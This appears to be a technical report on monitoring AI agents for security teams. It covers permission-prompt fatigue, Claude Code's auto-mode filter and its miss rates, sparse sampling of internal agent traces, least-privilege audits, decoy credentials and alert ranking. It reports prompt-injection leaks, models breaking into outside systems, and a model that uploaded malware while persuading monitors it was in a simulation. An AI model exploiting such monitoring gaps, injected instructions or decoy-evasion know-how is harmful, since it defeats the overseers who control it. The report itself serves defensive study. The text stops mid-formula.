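A permission prompt is like an alert that someone has to answer before the agent can continue. The person answering is usually a developer who wants to get on with the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

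Even careful developers can have a high approval rate. If only 1 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfectly careful developer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything. But a plan gives a developer more to disagree with than a single command does, and people may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than unsafe.

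Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written their own rules to allow some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node script, which is almost as permissive as allowing everything. These figures suggest that the exposure Fishbein found is common among Claude Code users generally, not just Intezer's customers.

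Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

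This is more direct evidence of alert fatigue than the experiments with SOC alerts provide, since people missed more threats as the prompts accumulated. It isn't conclusive, because testers who clicked through prompts without reading them may have reached 50 sooner, leaving the late group with more people who were careless from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful on real projects. Even so, 17% is a low starting point, and fatigue can't explain why most people approved a dangerous command early on.

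### The filter that replaced most prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. An AI model, rather than the developer, now judges the agent's riskier actions. In the experiment, the model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. Having a person check every command as well would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point, at least with people as inattentive as these.

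The filter is a form of selective monitoring. Anthropic says that searches, file reads and edits inside the project folder run unchecked, because they change nothing or are easy to undo. The filter checks shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine, unless a narrow rule already allows them. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reconsiders only what the first stage flagged. The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action.

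The table gives the filter's error rates in Anthropic's earlier tests.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

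The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but lets through two to three times as many harmful actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions where an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the filter to catch.

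In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent would overwrite the project's history to do so. SOC analysts face the same difficulty when deciding whether an agent's action was authorised.

A false-positive rate of 0.4% would be too high for alerts. If the invented company's agents ran all 500,000 daily actions through the filter, it would block about 2,000 harmless actions and four of the five harmful ones. Its precision would be 0.2%, and analysts would need 167 hours a day to check every block. Claude Code avoids this review work by sending the refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.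 Automatic blocking can therefore work at a false-positive rate that would overwhelm a SOC, as long as the agent can recover from mistaken blocks.

The low base rate also makes it hard to tell whether the filter is useful at a particular company. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the filter is useful. But if the false-positive rate is 0.4% and each session has 26 checked actions, false positives alone would produce the same figure.

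Evidence from real use is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag one mode more readily than the other.

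Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the filter missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the filter more information about its surroundings. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the changes, but the updated filter also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic had never seen.

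### How Anthropic reviews its own agents

Anthropic's staff use agents heavily, and the company has other AI models check what those agents do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of the same name, reports how much of the internal traffic these models checked.

| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---:|
| Model output with reasoning, from common agent software | All |
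| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Model output with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A further automated stage removes false positives and passes about 50 agent traces a week to researchers. At half an hour per trace, as in the earlier example of reviewing whole runs, reading them would take one person 25 hours a week. People probably read only a tiny share of all traces, but the commentary does not give the total. It also does not report how many of the 50 turn out to matter, which would show how well the automated stages select traces.

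The low sampling rates make harmful activity easy to miss. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its own risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the company samples individual calls at that rate, an agent that makes 100 harmful calls has an 18% chance of having at least one checked. If it samples whole runs, the chance is 0.2%. Some agent use was not monitored at all. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents by the end of August, so these rates may be out of date.

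Automated review can cover far more alerts than people could. During cybersecurity tests, several Claude models broke into real outside systems because a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, then discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed all of them. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 770,000 hours.

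The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring but tests the detection rate only weakly, because Anthropic already knew about all four and could design the search with them in mind. The four incidents involved seven runs. If each run left one transcript, fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts came from these incidents.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied most closely. Its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the Claude Code filter would have blocked two of the three. A new set of monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event caught two. They missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, because they treated as true the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

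## Designing monitoring to find overexposed access

Excess access exists whether or not an agent uses it, so a security team can find it in the agent's permissions and settings before anything suspicious happens. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a developer who connects a coding agent to GitHub, a site that stores code, using an older kind of access token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the developer can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools. The agent has the extra access as soon as the developer connects the token, but a log of its work would contain only the reads.

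Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack that exploited this kind of gap. Malicious instructions in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the attack, while alerts might well have missed it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a GitHub issue and sends the developer's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the agent has the developer's access to files and the network, the log contains only tool calls that look legitimate.

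It therefore makes sense to remove excess access first and use alerts to watch the access that agents keep.

### Listing agents and their owners

Finding overexposed access starts with a list of agents, because nobody can check the permissions of an agent they don't know about. Each entry records the agent's owner, its task, the accounts and keys it uses, the tools it can call, whether its permission prompts are on, and whether it has its own account or acts under a person's.

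The owner matters because someone has to say whether the agent needs each permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. Its review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

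A named owner also helps when alerts arrive. NHIMG, a group that publishes on the security of software accounts, recommends grouping alerts by account. A single stolen token can set off alerts in several tools, and grouping them lets analysts handle them as one case with one owner. NHIMG draws on a security vendor's post for this argument and gives no test results.

Tool connections are easy to overlook. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. A fixed key often works until someone cancels it, so an agent can keep its access long after a project ends. The paper also cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them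 valid. A company that searches its own machines for such files may find agents that nobody registered.

Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task, belong on the list too. *SkillScope* (2026) measured skills that do more than the user's task requires and found that the excess came mainly from their written instructions, so scanning only the scripts would miss much of it.

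### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

The team compares the permissions each agent holds with those the agent has used over a set period, such as 90 days. Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as one operation on one resource, for example reading the issues in one repository. A coarser unit can hide unused access. The GitHub token has one broad scope, which the agent uses every day, so comparing scopes would find nothing unused. But if the developer can reach 50 repositories, the token allows up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the issue summary needs two.

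The records of use have to cover the whole period. Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default, so they can't support a 90-day comparison. Logs from the databases and repositories that the agent connects to may cover the rest.

Suppose one of the invented company's 1,000 agents answers customers' questions about their orders. It takes 500 actions a day, which adds about 45,000 log entries in 90 days. The agent has 40 permissions and has used six, including reading support tickets and looking up deliveries. Of the 34 unused permissions, 29 reach things like shared calendars and public help pages. The other five reach customer records or secrets, so the analyst asks the owner about each one.

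| Unused permission | Owner's explanation | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Export the whole customer table | A developer needed it for a test last year | Remove it |
| Read stored payment details | Nobody can name a use | Remove it |
| Read passwords for other systems | It came with a standard role | Remove it |
| Merge duplicate customer records | A clean-up job runs every January | Grant it for one day each January |
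| Lock a customer's account | The agent needs it if a fraudster takes over an account | Keep it and alert on its first use |

The five findings take two and a half hours at half an hour each. The broad rule from the earlier worked case, which flags 1% of harmless actions, would raise about 450 alerts on this agent over the same period, which would take more than 37 hours to read. None of those alerts would reveal the five permissions, because the agent never used those permissions.

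If all 1,000 of the company's agents had five findings each, reviewing them would still take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. But companies often set up many agents in the same way. If the 1,000 agents shared 25 configurations, there would be 125 findings to review, which would take about 63 hours.

The team needs some way to decide which unused permissions to review first. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded privilege an agent's defences leave open, weights each unneeded action by how far its effects reach and whether anyone can undo them:

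| Action | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Reversible read or draft that affects only the user | 1 |
| Reversible action that affects someone else | 3 |
| Irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 |
| Irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

These weights suit payments and deletions better than secrets. Reading a password changes nothing, so it could score 1, the same as reading a public help page. Parkinson and colleagues also give reading the lowest weight, but they account for confidentiality separately. A company looking for overexposed data should therefore rank permissions first by the sensitivity of the data they reach, then by weights like these.

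### How large the gap is

The largest measurements come from Microsoft, which sold software for managing cloud permissions and so had a commercial interest in finding excess permissions. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covers 209 million accounts across Microsoft's customers' clouds in 2023. About 174 million were "workload identities", which belong to software rather than people. Workload identities used 3% of their permissions. For people and software together, the figure was 2%, and Microsoft classed half of all permissions as high-risk.

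Such percentages make the problem at any one account look more unusual than it is. More than half the accounts had access to every permission and every resource, and an account with that much access will always use a tiny fraction of it. A low percentage also doesn't show how much sensitive data is at risk. An account with 1,000 unused permissions on an empty test system is less worrying than an account with one unused permission to export customer records.

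Idle accounts explain part of the gap. In 2023, 40% of workload identities had not logged in or used any permission for 90 days. If idle and active accounts had the same number of permissions, the active ones would have used about 5% of theirs. Closing idle accounts is probably the easiest way to reduce the excess, although some may exist for emergencies.

Microsoft's earlier figures do not reliably show the trend, because the customers differed from year to year and the 2021 report used a different measure. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) drew on assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of accounts used less than 5% of their permissions. According to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023), the next edition used more than 500 assessments and found that accounts used 1% of their permissions.

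Academic research has also found excess privileges in automated software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that build and test code automatically, in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. This figure counts workflows with any excess, so it can't be compared with Microsoft's 3%.

Another study they cite tested 11 AI models as agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the models chose a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases, although a less powerful one would have worked. Comparing granted permissions with used ones can miss this problem, because an agent may use a permission it does not need, as did the agent that copied a whole macOS keychain to get one token. Analysts should therefore also check the most sensitive permissions an agent uses.

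### Access that is hard to judge

Some permissions are necessary but rarely used. A 90-day window misses a job that runs once a year on a fixed date about three-quarters of the time. A 13-month window would catch it, but would also leave unneeded access in place for over a year. The company can instead ask the owner before removing any permission and replace rarely used permissions with temporary ones.

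Agents make this harder because their behaviour varies. In Okta's *ADT CISO Tim Rains on why AI agent access is crucial* (2026), Rains, who heads security at the alarm company ADT, questions whether anyone can predict what privileges an agent will need. Rains recommends granting access when it is needed, requiring human approval for riskier actions and being able to revoke access quickly. Okta sells software for managing identities and access.

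*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a set of permissions for each task, which would be impractical to do for a human employee. The agent also can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. But the software can misjudge the task, and Parkinson and colleagues note that estimates of the permissions a task needs can be too narrow as well as too broad.

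They propose what they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others for a limited time, paying from a budget for as long as it holds them. Reading might cost 1 unit, writing 3 and administration 9. The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as handling untrusted input, reading sensitive data and communicating with the outside world in the same session. If a share φ of that combination is already present, the system multiplies the price by:

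1 / (1 − φ)

The price rises by half when one of the three elements is present and triples when two are present. The system refuses the third. The agent can see these prices and give back permissions to save budget, but Parkinson and colleagues have not tested whether agents would respond sensibly.

Letting users decide what agents can access is unlikely to remove much unneeded access, since Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found in a user study that people grant agents too much access. The paper also presents a model that predicts users' choices, with 94.4% accuracy on its high-confidence predictions. Because the model learns from what people allow, it could learn to allow too much.

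Overexposed access is harder to find when an agent inherits its permissions from a user. When an agent works under a developer's account, the log may not separate the agent's actions from the developer's. If the developer exports customer records every week and the agent never does, the agent will still appear to need the export permission. Removing that permission from the account would also stop the developer's work. Giving the agent a separate account, or a token with fewer rights than the developer's, solves both problems.

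Widely shared files are a similar case. Suppose an employee shared a folder of salary records with the whole company, and most people never noticed. An agent that can search files on an employee's behalf may find the folder within seconds. Reviewing the agent's permissions would not reveal the problem, because the list would contain only "search files", which the agent uses every day. To find such folders, the company has to check the sharing settings of its sensitive files as well as its agents' permissions. It can then change who can open them.

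That check depends on knowing which files are sensitive. Microsoft's 2024 report cites a figure of 40% for data loss caused by wrong labels, once as a share of organisations and once as a share of incidents. It's unclear which is right, but either would mean labels are often unreliable.

### Events that justify an alert

Even an agent with only the permissions it needs can do harm. The order agent, for example, could send a customer's order history to the wrong person. The company can cover much of this risk with alerts on five kinds of event.

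| Event | Why it matters | Harmless explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives an agent broad new access | The agent may now reach far more than its task requires | An approved change to the agent's job |
| An agent first uses a dormant permission | An attacker may be directing it, or its task may have changed | A yearly or emergency task |
| Someone turns off permission prompts | The agent can run commands without approval | The agent runs in an isolated environment |
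| An agent reads many secrets at once | One mistake could expose several systems | A planned change of passwords |
| An agent reads sensitive data and then sends data out | Information may have leaked | The task was to send that information |

Removing unused permissions prevents some of these alerts. If each dormant permission had a 1 in 1,000 chance of use on a given day, 1,000 agents with 34 each would produce 34 first-use alerts a day. Alerting only on the five sensitive permissions would reduce that to five. If every agent kept only one of the five, as the order agent did, there would be one alert a day. Removing a permission can still lead to refusals, and some agents respond by trying other methods, as Codex did with its Python installer. The SOC should group those attempts into one alert.

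Disabled prompts can trigger a benign alert. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers ran Codex without its prompts or built-in restrictions because each agent already worked inside a container that limited its outside connections. An analyst can close the alert quickly if it identifies the container. If a developer turns prompts off on an ordinary laptop, the analyst has an exposure to fix, like those Intezer counted.

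Agents can also read secrets during ordinary work. In the tests in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the test software had left keys for four AI providers in each coding agent's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. In one run, the agent listed its environment and printed all four keys. A rule that watched only password files would probably have missed this because, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out, reading environment variables leaves no record of file access. The company would need to watch for commands that list the environment, or stop putting unneeded keys there.

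A leak is the most serious event on the list and the hardest to recognise, since an agent sends data out through the same channels it uses for legitimate work. The alert has to connect a read with a later transmission in the same run, which is easier if both have the same trace ID. The team can narrow this rule in advance by listing the agents that can read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate externally. A hidden instruction is much less likely to make an agent leak data if the agent lacks any one of these capabilities.

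Fake secrets offer firmer proof. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, places them in the agent's environment and inspects the requests the agent sends. In one task, the agent has to look up an error count, but a file contains an instruction to include its environment variables, which the query doesn't need. If a fake secret appears in the outgoing request, the agent has disclosed it. A company could search its agents' outgoing requests in the same way, though a simple search would miss a secret that the agent had encoded or encrypted.

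### Decoy credentials and random checks

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate task requires. Any attempt to use it alerts the SOC. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work on honeypots, which are fake systems that attract attackers, and notes that decoy storage folders, accounts and secrets cost very little to run in the cloud.

AI agents may bypass decoys entirely, which weakens the usual argument for them, that any contact is suspicious. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys on small language models acting as attackers against a mock database. In two initial runs, a real key was on a debugging page and decoys were elsewhere on the system. The model ignored every decoy, took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

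Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model under three conditions.

| Debugging page | Successful exports | Attackers detected and blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contained the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Contained a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented every theft, and the decoy added detection but no further protection. This supports fixing excess access before adding decoys. The detection rate of 19 in 20 is probably a best case, because Ghifiardi told the model which pages to use, including the one with the decoy. An attacker who has to search may never find the decoy.

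A convincing decoy can also fool a legitimate agent. In a separate exercise, Ghifiardi gave an agent the correct key in its instructions. The agent visited the debugging page anyway, used the decoy key it found there instead and lost its access. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but even a low rate would matter. The invented company's agents complete about 10,000 runs a day. If one run in 10,000 used a decoy by mistake, there would be about 30 false alerts a month. With one real attack a month and a 95% chance of catching it, only about 3% of decoy alerts would be real. If mistakes happened once in a million runs, about 76% would be real.

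The company can reduce false alarms by alerting when someone tries to log in with a decoy credential and only recording when someone reads one. The coding agent that printed its environment would have read any decoy there, but it didn't try to use the keys. *PHANTOM* (2026) notes that skilled attackers recognise generic fake credentials because real ones contain details specific to the organisation. Adding those details would make a decoy more convincing to attackers, but probably also to legitimate agents.

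Ghifiardi recommends treating decoy use as a strong but inconclusive signal and responding in a limited, reversible way. The test system blocked only the client that used the decoy, and only for 15 minutes. In a cloud trial, the system refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of a decoy login, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

Random checks cover what the alerts and rankings leave out. Besides sampling agent traces, the company can sample the unused permissions that it ranked as harmless. By the sampling formula given earlier, if 10% of these permissions reached sensitive data, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. Finding such a permission would suggest that the sensitivity labels need correcting.

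### Records to keep even if nobody watches them

Months after an incident, investigators may need the user's request, the agent's tool calls, any approvals and a history of who gave the agent each permission. A current permission list is not enough because the agent's access may have changed since the incident.

Agent traces often lack approvals and timestamps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing traces through a security monitor. The traces rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor couldn't check whether approval had come before an action and could do little more than flag risky types of action.

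The law sets minimum periods for some organisations.

| Rule | Who must keep logs | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | 6 months |
| US memorandum M-26-14 | Federal agencies | 6 months searchable, 12 months retrievable |

The EU duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens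 job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that fixes an invoice page probably would not.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It lists the log's contents in detail only for remote biometric identification systems, and leaves open whether other systems' logs must include an agent's permissions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to comply, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor human oversight. This interpretation is not official, but a record of who delegated what would also help find overexposed access.

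The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) in May, replacing a 2021 directive. It covers agencies' own systems and those that contractors run for them. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that logs must have synchronised timestamps and be readily available to an agency's main SOC. The logs must include user identity and changes in privileges, according to PubKGroup's *Pentagon touts 80M in DOGE cuts but public receipts don't add up*. Those two items would let an investigator work out when an account gained its access.

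Six months of log retention may be too short for a difficult case. At the research centre that Yang and colleagues studied, one investigation took 253 days. A company that deleted its logs after six months could lose evidence before such an investigation ended, unless it exempted the relevant records from deletion.

Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* describes storage advice that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in August 2026. CISA warns that loading everything into one analytics platform becomes expensive and fragile, and that the platform may alter events as it processes them. It advises keeping some records immediately searchable, moving others to cheaper storage and protecting important evidence from changes. It also treats an AI system's conclusions as derived data, so an agency should keep the original event alongside any conclusion the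 AI draws from it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* ranks log sources by which to send to the SIEM first. It lists endpoint software first, then network devices, then Microsoft's domain controllers and directory services, which manage sign-ins and group membership. A company whose agents work mainly through online services would need to add logs from those services.

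### Cheaper storage and privacy

Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping a short record of each step and storing the full text elsewhere. The record includes the time, the person responsible, any approval, a pointer to the full text and a hash of that text. A hash is a short code computed from a text that changes if the text is altered even slightly, so an investigator can use it to check that a stored prompt or command is the original.

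Each record also includes the hash of the record before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. Someone who can replace the entire log can still hide the change by recalculating every hash. Signing the records, or storing copies of the latest hash where the log's administrators can't change them, makes such tampering much easier to detect.

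If the full text of an action and its result averaged 20 kilobytes, the invented company's 500,000 daily actions would produce about 3.7 terabytes a year. Short records of 500 bytes each would take up about 91 gigabytes. The company could keep the short records searchable and move the full text to slower storage. It shouldn't delete the full text too soon, because nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its hash.

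Separating the short record from the full prompts and tool results also limits who sees private information. Shah and Kathrotia keep the full text encrypted or under restricted access. An analyst can handle most alerts with the short record and request the full text when an investigation requires it.

Identifiers need protection too, and an ordinary hash of an employee number offers little, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. A company could use them for employee and customer numbers, so analysts could tell that two actions involved the same person without knowing who it was. Whoever has the key can still identify people, so the records remain personal data.

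European law affects how long these records are kept and what workers must be told. The text of Article 19 published by the Future of Life Institute makes the six-month minimum subject to other EU and national law, particularly on personal data. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* says employers that use a high-risk system in the workplace must tell affected workers and their representatives.

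## Tests of selective methods on recorded alerts and agent traces

After a company has removed unneeded permissions and limited its alerts to a few kinds of event, its analysts may still have more alerts than they can read. Researchers have tested several ways to choose among them automatically. Software can rank alerts by risk so that analysts read the most suspicious ones first. Simple rules can pick out agent actions for an AI auditor to examine. An AI model can also investigate each alert and close the ones it considers harmless.

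Most of the evidence comes from recorded or simulated data. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of alert screening and found that only nine used evidence from real SOCs. Just one tested its method in more than one environment, and few tested against an attacker trying to evade the method.

### Ranking alerts by risk

Risk-based alerting judges an alert partly by what else has happened on the same machine or account. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer within a day could mean that malware is stealing data. Users of software from the security company Splunk have promoted the method since 2018, and some report large gains. One company's "true positive rate", probably the share of its alerts that were real, rose from 7% to 33%.

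Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the method in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). They scored every alert from 0 to 1 on each of five signals and ranked alerts by a weighted average of the scores. They measured each ranking by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

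| Signal | What raises an alert's score | Average weight | Mean AUROC alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Severity | The rule's author rated it as more serious | 12% | 0.72 |
| Accumulation | More alerts on the same machine within a minute | 24% | 0.81 |
| Variety | More kinds of alert on the same machine within an hour | 44% | 0.87 |
| Rarity | Fewer alerts from the same rule within a day | 10% | 0.48 |
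| Irregular timing | Less regular gaps between a rule's alerts within a day | 10% | 0.57 |

Uetz and colleagues tried 1,001 combinations of weights on each of eight datasets and kept the best for each. They then ranked each dataset's alerts using the average of the best weights from the other seven, so that no ranking was tested on the data used to choose its weights. The combined ranking had a mean AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

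The difference was large in the two datasets where attack alerts were rarest. In one, 44 of the 9,186 alerts were attack alerts. Analysts who read only the top tenth of the ranking would have seen 43 of them, compared with about 29 if they had ranked by severity. In the other, 51 of the 1,819 alerts were attack alerts, and analysts would have seen 50 of them, compared with about 8.

A mean AUROC of 0.92 is less impressive for a SOC that can read only a tiny share of its alerts. It means that, on average, 8% of false alerts rank above an attack alert. The invented company has about 5,000 false alerts a day, so an average of about 400 would rank above an attack alert, and the analyst can read only 96 alerts. If alerts were ranked by severity, the average would be 1,400. Some attack alerts would still be near the top, but the analyst could miss many others.

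The best results also require a delay of about half an hour, because the ranking counts alerts that come after the one it is scoring as well as those before it. Uetz and colleagues describe this delay as manageable. When they counted only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell to 0.75, hardly better than severity alone, so a SOC that has to stop attacks within minutes would gain little on average.

Seven of the eight datasets came from test environments with simulated users. The eighth contained real work on a company's servers along with a simulated attack, and the ranking was almost perfect on it. But attacks were far more common in all eight than in a real SOC. Attack alerts made up 0.5% to 98% of each dataset, compared with the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues found at their research centre. Uetz and colleagues left out a set of 130,000 alerts because only two came from the attack, which would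 have made the results unstable. This was statistically sound, but it removed the case most like a SOC's daily work.

### Why the ranking could fail on AI agents

None of the datasets included AI agents, whose normal work could falsely raise the most heavily weighted signals. A coding agent setting up a project can do several things within an hour that older rules treat as signs of an attack. If each action matches a different rule, the agent's alerts will score high on variety, just as alerts from a multi-step attack would. They will also score high on accumulation if the agent works in bursts.

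The table compares this agent with an intruder who quietly steals one file. The scores are invented, but the weights are the averages Uetz and colleagues found.

| Signal | Busy coding agent | Quiet theft |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severity | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accumulation | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Variety | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rarity | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Irregular timing | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | 0.78 | 0.35 |

The harmless agent ranks well above the thief. Yang and colleagues recorded a similar real attack, in which someone mined cryptocurrency through an internal account and set off a single alert.

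Rarity and irregular timing were poor signals of an attack even without agent activity. One attack can set off thousands of alerts in a few minutes, so its alerts are not rare within the period the rarity signal covers. In one dataset, most of the attack alerts came in two short bursts, which the timing calculation treated as a regular pattern. Harmless login alerts were spread unevenly over the day, so they looked more suspicious than the attack. Leaving out both signals raised the mean AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.93. Agents that do varied work at odd hours would probably make these signals even less useful, because many harmless alerts would be rare and irregular.

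Rarity can help if it is applied to rules instead of single alerts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A match with score s counts for less if its rule fires often, so with f matches a day its weight is:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Each new match, with weight w, then raises the risk r of the person or machine concerned to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). A match with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if the rule fires 100 times. With a limit of ten false positives a day, this method found 49% of attacks, while a version that reduced the weight of frequently firing rules much less found 10%.

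The discount would soon reduce the effect of a rule that fires on routine agent work, but it would also help attackers who do the same things. When Canale added 300 harmless new programs a day to the simulation, the detection rate for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. Coding agents that install software every day could have the same effect in a real company. A SOC could instead compare each agent run with other runs of the same task, but neither Canale nor Uetz and colleagues tested that.

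Attackers could also exploit the ranking by waiting more than an hour between steps, which would keep their variety scores low. Uetz and colleagues point out that this is harder than it seems, because a single step often triggers several rules at once.

### A rule gate before an AI auditor

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested selective review on agents' own actions. An AI auditor can judge an action in the light of everything the agent did before it, but auditing every action is expensive. Their system therefore uses a cheap set of rules, called a gate, to decide which actions the auditor examines before the agent carries them out. The gate has two types of rule:

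- A single-event rule checks only the pending action, such as whether it is a shell command containing certain words.
- A sequence rule also checks earlier steps in the trace, such as whether an agent that is about to send a message has already read sensitive data.

The auditor receives the agent's most recent records, the task and a description of the rules that fired. It judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, then blocks the action and stops the agent.

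Zhang and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the auditor, and had the same model write the gate's rules and the auditor's instructions. It started with one rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out. In each of five rounds, it studied harmful runs that the system had missed and harmless runs that it had flagged, then proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues accepted a change only if it increased:

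J = detection rate − false-positive rate − λ × (C / C₀)

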